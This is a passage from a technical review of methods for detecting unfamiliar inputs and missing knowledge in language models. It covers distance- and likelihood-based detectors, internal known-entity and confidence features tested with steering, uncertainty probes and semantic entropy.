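The text's distance is the sum of these squared differences over all heads. In the example, with a query of (1, 1), the familiar text's tokens have values of 2 and −2. If the weights are proportional to the exponentials of the values, the weighted average is about 1.93, the same as the reference set's. Both tokens of the unfamiliar text have a value of 0, so its average is 0 and the detector can tell the texts apart.

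Training adjusts the queries to make the distances small on familiar texts. Queries of zero would achieve this trivially, so the training objective also penalizes small queries. The language model itself doesn't change. If every token gets equal weight and there are as many heads as numbers in the hidden state, the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance. Developers can also train on examples of unfamiliar text, and in the summarization tests, using more of them improved detection.

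Hofmann and colleagues repeated the BBC summarization test and trained an English-to-French translation model for a second test. They set each detector to accept 95 per cent of familiar texts and measured the percentage of unfamiliar texts it also accepted. The table gives averages over several unfamiliar datasets, for detectors trained without unfamiliar examples. Deep SVDD, the best earlier method on the summarization inputs, trains a small network to map familiar texts close to a single point.

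| Unfamiliar texts missed (%) | Summarization, from input | Summarization, from output | Translation, from input | Translation, from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | – | 63.2 | – | 77.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 39.7 | 41.5 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Deep SVDD | 27.8 | 32.3 | 83.1 | 85.7 |
| AP-OOD | 4.7 | 16.3 | 75.3 | 70.4 |

In summarization, AP-OOD reduced the share of missed CNN and Daily Mail articles from 74 to 13 per cent when it used the input. In translation it was the best method on average, but it still missed at least 70 per cent of unfamiliar sentences. Perplexity was more competitive in translation than in summarization, which Hofmann and colleagues attribute to aleatoric uncertainty. A sentence has few good translations, while an article has many good summaries, so a spread of probability in translation is more likely to reflect missing knowledge.

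### Likelihoods and their ratio

A language model already assigns a probability to any text, so a simpler measure of familiarity would be that probability, called the text's likelihood. It is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens, each at most 1, so it shrinks as the text gets longer. A 20-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1 has a likelihood of 10⁻²⁰. A 200-token post whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a likelihood of about 10⁻⁶⁰, although the model predicts its tokens far better.

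Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, found an extreme case of this effect. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on long posts from online newsgroups and tested whether likelihood could separate these posts from short sentences in film reviews. The AUROC was 0.008, so the unfamiliar sentences almost always had the higher likelihood.

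Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over tokens, but it still measures only how probable an input is under the training data. Whether the input is unfamiliar also depends on how probable it is under the other sources it might have come from. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar values from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same low density. But if both sources are equally common, a value of 2 is about 7 times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, while a value of −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar. Flagging low density gives an AUROC of about 0.86, compared with 0.92 for simply flagging high values.

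If the familiar source and the source of all other inputs were both known, the best possible score would be the ratio of an input's probabilities under the two. Zhang and colleagues approximate this ratio by using a fine-tuned language model to represent the familiar source and its base model to represent everything else. The score is the input's likelihood under the base model divided by its likelihood under the fine-tuned model.

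Length then matters much less, because it lowers both likelihoods. Suppose the base model gives each token of the 200-token post a probability of 0.4 and the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5. The base model's likelihood divided by the fine-tuned model's is 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁹, so the post looks very familiar. If the base model gives each token of the short sentence 0.12 and the fine-tuned model gives each 0.1, the ratio is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and the sentence looks unfamiliar. In the test with newsgroup posts and film reviews, using the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.008 to 1.000.

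The ratio was worse than plain likelihood at detecting spam text messages, with an AUROC of 0.866 compared with 0.960. Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers misspell words to get past filters. These messages don't resemble the ordinary language that the base model represents, so the ratio misses some of them for the same reason that the relative Mahalanobis distance misses the point (12, 0).

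Questions are even harder because they are short. Zhang and colleagues tested MetaMath, a Llama-2 model fine-tuned for mathematics, on competition problems mixed with general yes-or-no questions. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.13. Because a specialized model often gives strange answers outside its field, they then let the model answer first and included the answer in the score. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath performed a percentage calculation and answered "30". The ratio for the answer given the question had an AUROC of 0.75 for MetaMath, but only 0.13 for a legal model tested on the same yes-or-no questions. For the legal model, the ratio for the answer alone reached 0.89. A developer would need to test the different versions of the score on some unfamiliar questions to find out which to use.

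The likelihood ratio measures how far an input is from the fine-tuning data. It uses the pretrained model to represent unfamiliar text, so it was not designed to detect questions that go beyond the pretraining data.

### Do sparse data leave a "stretched" representation?

The scores so far treat hidden states as points and don't account for how sparse pretraining data affect them. Informally, the representation may get "stretched" away from its context. A testable version of this idea is that the model builds the hidden state of a rare input from features of more common neighbours, and so loses details that the context specifies. For the village clerk of 1840, the hidden state might contain features for English villages, nineteenth-century officials and birth years, but nothing specific to this clerk. The model would then give a typical birth year, as it would if its answers drifted toward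 a constant guess.

A survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), describes a method based on a similar idea. It uses the gap between a model's hidden state and the state that an ideal model would have. Epistemic uncertainty is at most this gap times a constant that depends on the model's weights. Nobody has the ideal model, so the method approximates the gap with a small set of interpretable features that the real model's state may lack.

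At least three measurements could bear on the hypothesis, though the first two are less straightforward than they seem.

A state built from common features may lie close to the mean of the reference set, so its Mahalanobis distance could be small. More specifically, the states for two obscure clerks should be closer together than the states for two famous politicians when the two pairs of questions are equally similar.

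**Reconstruction error.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a hidden state into a few features from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the state from them. A large error in the rebuilt state means that the original contains something the dictionary can't represent. But a state made up of common features should be easy to rebuild, so under the hypothesis the error should be small and the feature for the specific person should be missing from the combination. Errors can also reflect gaps in the text used to train the autoencoder.

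Features in one layer tend to lead to particular features in the next. If a model combines features that rarely occur together, the sequence of features across layers might be unusual even when each feature is common.

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes a detector based on the third measurement, using Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. At each layer, a sparse autoencoder converts the hidden states into activations of about 16,000 features. The detector averages these activations over the text, removes features that are active in too many texts, and keeps the ten strongest. It estimates how often each feature in one layer precedes each feature in the next, using only familiar texts. A new text gets a high score if its transitions are improbable.

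The transitions contained information beyond the features themselves. In a preliminary test that only checked whether a text's features had appeared in familiar texts, the average AUROC was 0.84. Checking pairs of features across adjacent layers raised it to 0.92, and checking sequences of three did not improve it further. The table compares the full detector with the likelihood ratio, both on the 2-billion-parameter model.

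| Familiar texts and unfamiliar texts | Layer transitions (AUROC) | Likelihood ratio (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts and film-review sentences | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| One category of news and the other three | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Five kinds of voice-assistant command and two others | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 150 kinds of user request and requests outside them | 0.74 | 0.87 |

The detector did clearly better only on the news categories. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute its failure on the 150 kinds of request to features so coarse that quite different requests activate overlapping sets of them. Some of its other mistakes were more reasonable. When business news was the familiar category, the technology articles it accepted most readily were about company earnings, such as a report that Intel had posted higher profits.

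These experiments don't test the hypothesis about sparse data. Film reviews, technology news and requests to a voice assistant are all common kinds of text, so switching from one to another changes the topic, but the pretraining data very probably cover both. The other detectors described above don't test the hypothesis either.

A direct test would need a model with searchable pretraining data, such as OLMo-2. Researchers could ask the same questions about people who have similar names but appear in the data at very different rates, and check whether the measurements change with the number of mentions. They could then continue training the model on new documents about some of the obscure people. If the hypothesis is right, the hidden states for those people should become more distinct from one another, and the answers should become less generic.

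### An unfamiliar input is not always a hard one

The objection from Li and colleagues applies to most of these methods, even those that score well. A network may lack the features that would distinguish a new source from a familiar one, as with the dog and the cat. They also note that even when the network has useful features, these may be a small minority, so noise from the other features hides the difference when the distance includes all of them.

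To measure the effect, Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images themselves to select the directions that best distinguished them. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so nobody could choose them in advance. The relative distance helped with one older type of image network but made little difference or did harm with the newer ones.

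Nearly all this evidence comes from image classifiers. Li and colleagues include one language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they set the threshold on its uncertainty scores to accept 95 per cent of familiar examples, over 90 per cent of examples from two other datasets also passed. However, this test used the model's confidence rather than an input's distance from the training data.

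The translation experiments by Ren and colleagues are a better test because they measured both how unfamiliar each dataset looked and how well the model translated it. AUROC here measures how well the input's relative distance separates each dataset from familiar sentences. BLEURT is an automatic score of translation quality from 0 to 1 that correlates well with human judgement. The model's translations of familiar sentences had a BLEURT score of 0.674.

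| Dataset | AUROC for unfamiliarity | Translation quality (BLEURT) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal texts | 0.389 | 0.781 |
| News test from 2014 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Medical texts | 0.840 | 0.643 |
| Film and television subtitles | 0.969 | 0.552 |
| The Koran | 0.957 | 0.491 |

The 2014 news test looked unfamiliar, but the model translated it about as well as familiar sentences or better. An older measure, BLEU, scored it slightly lower, at 39.8 compared with 41.8. A detector used to catch errors would have raised many false alarms on this test. A warning would have been justified for the subtitles and the Koran. Legal texts looked even more familiar than the familiar sentences, probably because they shared so much vocabulary with the training data, and the model translated them best.

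The summaries also show the opposite failure, in which the model handles a familiar-looking input badly. Ren and colleagues had people rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets, then used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well each score ranked them by quality. Among BBC articles, the input's relative distance was useless for finding bad summaries, with a correlation of 0.015, compared with 0.256 for perplexity. Across all four datasets pooled, distance had the higher correlation, at 0.336 compared with 0.300 for perplexity.

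Pooling the datasets helps because they differ in average quality and distance separates them well. Distance can therefore flag a whole kind of input as risky but miss the risky cases within a familiar kind. For a language model that answers questions, finding those cases is often more important. A question about an obscure clerk looks much like one about a famous politician, so a detector that averages over the whole question will give them similar scores.

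Distance and confidence can still complement each other. In the pooled test, ranking summaries by the sum of their perplexity rank and the rank of their own relative distance gave a correlation of 0.415, higher than either score alone. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier distance scores performed poorly on generated text. It therefore computes a Mahalanobis distance for every token and layer and uses these distances as inputs to a supervised method, so the resulting score no longer measures unfamiliarity alone. The method resembles probes, which learn from hidden states whether answers are correct.

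### Which reference set?

All these scores depend on a reference set, and it is rarely practical to use a large language model's pretraining data, the obvious choice. Besides the secrecy and breadth of these data, Hofmann and colleagues mention that models are trained in several phases on different data, so it is unclear which phase should define "familiar".

Even open pretraining data would make a poor reference set. A mean and covariance computed from trillions of tokens would combine poems, tax forms and computer code into a single distribution. A plainly worded English question could easily lie near the center of that distribution, whatever its subject. Fitting thousands of smaller distributions might work better, but it would require deciding how finely to divide the data, and dividing it by topic would not show whether it contains a particular fact.

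Researchers therefore use a small set of examples in place of the full training data. Ren and colleagues used 10,000 news articles for summarization and 100,000 sentence pairs for translation. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* likewise fits its distance scores to the training questions of each task it tests. A high score then means only that the input is unlike those examples. There are also theoretical limits on how well any detector can learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs without examples of them.

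A small reference set is less of a problem when a developer wants a model to do only one job, which is the use Shaheen and Mendelson have in mind. For example, a company that deploys an assistant for banking questions has a collection of typical requests and wants to reject or redirect everything else, including questions the model could answer well. The company only needs to know whether a new request resembles its usual ones, and the reference set consists of those usual requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar use of the likelihood ratio, to decide whether a specialized model or a general one should answer.

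The developer still has to decide what counts as unusual. Li and colleagues point out that models should cope with many changes in input, such as when a hospital installs a new scanner. A banking assistant that turned away customers for writing in dialect would flag the wrong kind of difference. The assistant would also need another signal for whether it can answer questions within its scope, since a question about the fees on a discontinued account looks like any other banking question, whether or not the model has the answer.

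## Features inside the network that mark what the model knows

A chatbot will often decline to discuss an obscure person but answer the same question about a famous one. Something inside the network must therefore distinguish the two names, even though a distance averaged over the whole question is nearly the same in both cases.

Some researchers search for features that the model uses when it answers or declines, then change those features and check whether the response changes. Others train a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input, to predict a label such as "right" or "wrong". Probes are easier to build, but they can pick up any pattern that correlates with their labels, including patterns that don't affect the model's behaviour.

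### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such features in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the models complete statements about them. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the entities in between.

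They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each name and used sparse autoencoders to break it into features. They scored each feature by taking the share of unknown names that activated it and subtracting the share of known names that did. A feature active on 80 per cent of unknown names and 5 per cent of known ones would score 0.75. To avoid features specific to films or basketball, they judged each feature by its lowest score across the four types of entity. They also excluded features active on more than 2 per cent of random tokens.

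The best features came from the middle layers. In the smaller model, "Michael Jordan" activates the known-entity feature, while "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown-entity feature. *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine" count as known, while "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" count as unknown.

An entity counts as "known" here if the model could recall some facts about it, since the labels come from the model's answers and not from counts in the pretraining data. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that lucky guesses may have put some entities in the wrong group. They also tested 283 titles of songs released after the models' training cutoff. The unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity features less often. A few titles may match older text, but this is a rare test on material that the pretraining data mostly lacked.

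Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by adding the feature's direction to the hidden state while the model runs, a technique called activation steering. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. It normally declined some of them, but it declined nearly all when they added the unknown-entity direction. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write in that direction, it refused much less often. Adding the known-entity direction changed the refusal rate less, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent basketball player whom it otherwise declined to discuss. All these effects were weaker in the larger model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, so the experiment shows what the direction can do at an extreme strength.

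The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any fine-tuning for chat, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning repurposed a mechanism learned in pretraining. Telling familiar names from unfamiliar ones is useful in pretraining, even though refusing is not, because the model can retrieve facts for a familiar name and can only guess for an unfamiliar one. The behavior of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, is consistent with this explanation. Some heads copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt, and they attend less to the name when it is unfamiliar. Adding the unknown-entity direction weakened this copying even for well-known names.

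The model's own report is much less reliable. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, the smaller Gemma model tended towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering changed this only slightly. A model can therefore have a usable internal recognition signal without expressing it when asked.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how recognition leads to an answer or a refusal in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the network from 30 million features that are easier to interpret, then computed which features strengthened or weakened which others on a given prompt. The substitute is imperfect, so they checked their conclusions by changing the same features in the original model.

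Their invented-sounding example is Michael Batkin. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside any chat, Haiku continued with pickleball, a guess at a typical ending for such a sentence. In a chat, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The chat response came about roughly as follows:

1. The chat format activated a group of "can't answer" features. These seem to be active by default for any question a user asks.
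2. The name activated "unfamiliar name" features, which also seem to be the default for names, and these strengthened the "can't answer" features.
3. The word "sport" activated features that favour naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweighed them.

With Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed both default groups. Haiku answered "Basketball".

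Refusing by default is the kind of change this report suggested earlier for models whose answers drift towards a typical guess. Fine-tuning appears to have made "I can't answer" the typical response in a chat, and recognition has to override it before the model will answer.

The interventions mostly supported this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made Haiku name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have captured only part of the mechanism. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the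 prompts they try, and that the cases they published are the successes.

The circuit misfires when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly, and they suppressed the refusal. When the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

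So the features labelled "known answer" can respond to the name even when the model has no answer. This doesn't show up with an obscure village clerk, because the name is as unfamiliar as the birth year. But the model can recognize a famous person's name without knowing a minor fact about them, and then the default refusal gives no protection. An unreviewed forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes a related failure in Arabic. The model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering its entity features also worked on this false association.

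### Raising and lowering confidence

If recognizing a name is too coarse a signal, a model might still have an internal confidence in a particular answer and use it to decide whether to respond. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a Google DeepMind study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They converted SimpleQA, a collection of difficult factual questions, into multiple-choice questions with four options.

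The researchers first gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions without an option to abstain, and it got 63.7 per cent right. They rescaled the probability it gave to its chosen option to match its accuracy on another 1,000 questions. They then added abstaining as a fifth option and warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how easily a search could find relevant information. When its confidence was about 77 per cent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

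However, the abstentions did not pick out errors well. Accuracy on the questions that GPT-4o still answered rose only to 69.1 per cent, and if its choices were otherwise unchanged, it would have got about 60 per cent of the declined questions right. The rescaled probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90 on the calibration questions, so they contained much more information about errors than GPT-4o used in choosing when to abstain.

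To test whether confidence affects abstention or is only correlated with it, Kumaran and colleagues used steering. This requires access to hidden states, so they used Gemma 3 27B. They chose 50 questions that it had answered correctly, 25 where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 where the preference was weak. They subtracted the average hidden state of the weak group from that of the strong group to get a direction for confidence. They then added or subtracted this direction at 1.5 to 6 per cent of the hidden state's length, far less than in the experiments with known and unknown names.

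On 500 other questions, Gemma normally abstained 28.2 per cent of the time. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent. Statistical analysis attributed about two thirds of the effect to probability moving between the abstention option and the real answers, and another quarter to a change in how readily the model abstained at a given confidence.

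This is good evidence that an internal quantity controls abstention. It is less clear that this quantity should be called "confidence", because the researchers built the direction from the model's preference for answering over abstaining. They may have partly adjusted the model's tendency to choose option five.

In a last experiment, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80 per cent, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46 per cent. The same instruction had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80 per cent. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings and used the most effective one. With 13 of the 20, Gemma abstained on more than 80 per cent of questions when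 the threshold was 100 per cent. A developer therefore can't assume that writing "answer only if you are 90 per cent sure" in a prompt will make a model apply that threshold.

For a warning signal, the most important result is that Gemma's hidden states just before it answered separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. Token-based confidence did little better, at 0.62. A probe could use the same hidden states, though, to predict much of the variation in both token-based confidence and the confidence Gemma later stated in words. Hidden states at the end of the question, before the options appeared, predicted almost nothing about either. In this setting, the confidence signal seems to come from comparing the options, not from recognizing an unfamiliar subject.

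Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, even after they accounted for token-based confidence, which was better at identifying errors. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a follow-up on Gemma 4 31B, tested whether the internal state behind stated confidence affects abstention by itself. The researchers steered the model along the part of stated confidence that is independent of token-based confidence. Lowering it made the model abstain more often. Raising it had a smaller effect, perhaps because abstentions were already rare.

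A signal can thus strongly influence whether a model answers and still predict poorly which answers are wrong. Training would have to make the model's internal confidence a better predictor of its errors, as well as strengthen the link between that confidence and abstention.

### Kinds of uncertainty during reasoning

Current models often reason at length before they answer, and may become unsure at one step without showing it in the conclusion. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to read uncertainty from the hidden state at every token. It distinguishes four sources: ambiguity, incomplete information, conflicting evidence, and general uncertainty not tied to a particular cause. Incomplete information is closest to extrapolation, though it also covers facts missing from the question.

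The method requires no labelled answers. It starts with lists of words that express uncertainty or certainty and assigns them to the four categories. It then finds a direction for each word in a middle layer, using the average effect that small changes in that layer have on the final layer, where the network converts hidden states into token probabilities. For each category, it subtracts the average direction of the certainty words from that of the uncertainty words. Finally, it adjusts the four resulting directions to make them perpendicular.

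To score a whole response, the method looks at the hidden state at the marker that closes the reasoning and measures how far it points along each direction. It rescales these four values so that only their proportions matter, then applies a function that keeps positive values large and shrinks negative ones towards zero. The length of the resulting list is the uncertainty score. If all four values are equal and positive, the score is about 2.6, and if they are equal and negative, it is about 0.6. The method multiplies this score by the average entropy over the reasoning. (Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.)

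Braun and colleagues tested three models with 24 to 31 billion parameters on reasoning, mathematics and trivia questions. Wrong answers tend to come after longer reasoning, so a score that only tracks length can look good. To control for this, they also compared answers of similar length. The table gives the average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Score | All answers | Answers of similar length |
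|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Feature-Gaps, a direction fitted on labelled data | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| U-Space score multiplied by entropy | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The combined score performed best of the 13 methods compared. The gain over entropy alone was modest, about three percentage points at similar length, but it appeared in all three models. Feature-Gaps lost much of its advantage in the second column, which suggests that it relied partly on length.

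There is less evidence on *why* a model is uncertain. In one example, a model is asked whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia. The method classifies the tokens as incomplete information where the model states that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness, and as conflicting evidence where it contrasts Hamlet's love with his cruelty. But it classifies the final word, "her", as general uncertainty. The method scores each token on the four categories, and the scores always add up to one, so every token gets some mixture of them even if the model is certain.

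Steering provides some further support, since adding one of the directions could make a model hesitate over simple questions, which shows that the directions affect behaviour. The accuracy tests only check whether the combined score predicts errors, not whether the score for incomplete information rises when the pretraining data lack the answer.

### How a probe works

U-Space derives its directions from words. A probe learns its direction from examples, in three steps:

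1. Run the model on many inputs and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, such as the last token before the answer.
2. Give each hidden state a label, for instance 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.
3. Find one weight for each number in the hidden state so that the weighted sum is high for examples labelled 1 and low for those labelled 0.

The language model doesn't change. For a new input, the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.3. The total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, which gives a probability of about 0.69. This is called a linear probe. Developers can also use a small neural network as the probe, or train the probe together with the model,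 as Yax and colleagues do.

The label determines what the probability means. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), for example, look for a direction that marks whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. They choose it by adding candidate directions to the hidden states and measuring how each affects abstention. Such a direction could work very well for questions about a supplied document but give little information about whether the pretraining data covered a topic.

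The choice of examples matters as much. If a calibration set has easy geography questions and hard sports questions, a probe can predict most of the labels by recognizing the topic. It will then give false warnings on easy sports questions, and its score on the original mixture will not reveal the problem.

### Labels from a larger model

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained probes to recognize epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that more knowledge would remove. Their models are old by current standards, but we can still learn from the study's design.

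Ordinary text isn't labelled by type of uncertainty, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model to label it. They selected tokens that a small model, LLaMA 7B, was uncertain about. If a 30-billion-parameter model was nearly certain of the next token, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If the larger model was about equally uncertain, they put the token in a second class.

In a biographical passage about the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, for example, the small model was unsure of the first name of his doctoral supervisor, Max Born. Its leading guesses were Max, Arnold and Albert. The larger model was much more certain.

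The researchers removed two shortcuts. Models tend to be uncertain in the same places, so the researchers compared only tokens on which the small model's entropy fell within a narrow band. The preceding token can also reveal the class, since almost anything may follow a full stop. They therefore balanced the two classes for each preceding token. After this filtering, the best threshold on the small model's entropy had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. The table shows the results for a linear probe trained only on Wikipedia.

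| Test text | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles newer than the models' training data | 0.94 |
| Questions and answers from Stack Exchange | 0.88 |
| Computer code | 0.82 |
| Proceedings of the European Parliament, in several languages | 0.79 |

The probe performed worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, but still far above chance. A probe that had only memorized which words precede a fact in Wikipedia should have done badly on code. This suggests that the small model's hidden states contain more general information about whether more knowledge would remove its uncertainty.

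These scores come from an easy version of the task. The test sets had equal numbers of both classes and left out intermediate cases, in which the larger model was somewhat more certain. In a plainer account of the work, Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their probes still miss too many cases to be practical on realistic, unbalanced text.

The labels also limit what the probes can show about extrapolation. The two LLaMA models share their training data. If those data don't establish the village clerk's birth year, both models will be uncertain, and the method will put the token in the same class as an open-ended sentence. The epistemic label mostly marks what a larger model could learn from the same text but the smaller one didn't. That helps in deciding when to consult a larger model, but it misses questions that a model of any size couldn't answer from that text.

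Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no larger model once a threshold is set. It puts a possible answer into the prompt and checks whether the model copies it. Suppose a model splits its probability between Sweden, Norway and Europe when completing "Vänern is the largest lake in". If the prompt already contains "Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden", the probability of Sweden should rise sharply when the sentence is repeated, because there can be only one answer. If the prompt contains "Sweden has beautiful landscapes", other completions of "Sweden has beautiful", such as "cities", should remain likely. The method tries each likely token in turn and records the lowest entropy that results.

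On LLaMA models, this test reached an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with about 0.55 for simple entropy. It failed on Pythia, another model family, which tended to repeat whatever was in the prompt. Unlike the probe, the test could in principle flag the clerk's birth year, since it only measures whether the model treats the question as having a single answer.

### Correctness probes on new tasks

Users usually care more about errors than about types of uncertainty, so many researchers train probes to predict whether an answer is correct. Two studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about how well such probes work on new tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* trained linear probes to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones on different tasks and found that the resulting directions had little in common. Probes trained to use only a few of the numbers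 in the hidden state relied on almost entirely different numbers for different tasks. Combining several probes or training on a mixture of tasks did not solve the problem.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reported more favourable results. Probes trained on simple true and false statements also worked on logically altered statements, such as negations, and on question answering. This did not hold for every model, and more capable models tended to have a more consistent direction for truth.

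The different labels may explain part of the disagreement. To classify "Paris is in France", a probe has to detect whether the statement agrees with what the model has learned. Predicting whether a model's own answer is right requires detecting signs of whatever causes errors on that task, which could be a forgotten fact in trivia and a dropped digit in arithmetic. There is no obvious reason why the network should represent all of these in the same way. The probes trained on Wikipedia may have transferred to code because their label, whether a larger model would be nearly certain of the next token, has the same meaning in any text.

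Shortcuts are another likely cause of failure. A supervised score that relies partly on response length, as Feature-Gaps seems to, will become less reliable when a new task changes how length relates to correctness. Braun and colleagues report that their label-free score transfers more reliably than supervised ones, which fits this explanation. A high AUROC on held-out questions from the same collection is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on a new task. A developer should withhold whole tasks from the calibration set and test the probe on those, though the pretraining data may still cover them well.

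### Creating examples of not knowing

Training a correctness probe requires examples of wrong answers, which are scarce when a strong model answers nearly every available question correctly. The few errors left in the calibration set may come mostly from misleading wording or wrong answer keys rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this by making the model worse on questions it can already answer. It does this through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, or unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. Either method can leave the model not knowing answers that the researchers have, so they can train a signal on these cases without a supply of harder questions.

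The approach works only if artificial ignorance resembles real ignorance inside the network. Dropout disturbs the whole hidden state, so a probe might learn to detect that disturbance instead of ignorance. Unlearning may suppress an answer but leave the name familiar, which would resemble the Karpathy error more than a question about an unknown clerk. Songs, people and events from after the training cutoff would make a good test, because the model really doesn't know about them.

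## Disagreement between sampled answers and between models

Unlike correctness probes, methods based on disagreement need no examples of wrong answers, because a program can check whether answers match without knowing which is right. If the training data don't determine a village clerk's birth year, a model asked for it ten times should give several different years, and ten separately trained models should tend to give different years. If the question is instead the capital of Rwanda, all the answers should match.

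Comparing a model's sampled answers measures its output consistency, which is how strongly its probability is concentrated on one answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Consistency is a sign of knowledge only if the model's answers vary when it lacks knowledge. A model that guesses "English" as the original language of every obscure film will be consistent without knowing anything about them. A model fine-tuned to state its confidence may also end up reporting little more than its output consistency.

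### Semantic entropy

Two answers can differ in wording and agree in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy of these three answers is 0.94 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Merging the two answers that mean Paris leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. Kuhn and colleagues call this second figure semantic entropy. They compute it in three steps:

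1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A smaller language model judges whether each of two answers, read together with the question, implies the other. If both do, the answers go in the same group.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p.

If a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, p can be the share of samples in each group. Ten samples in groups of 6, 3 and 1 give an entropy of −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats. The entropy is highest, about 2.30, when all ten answers differ in meaning, and 0 when all ten are identical, even if they are all wrong.

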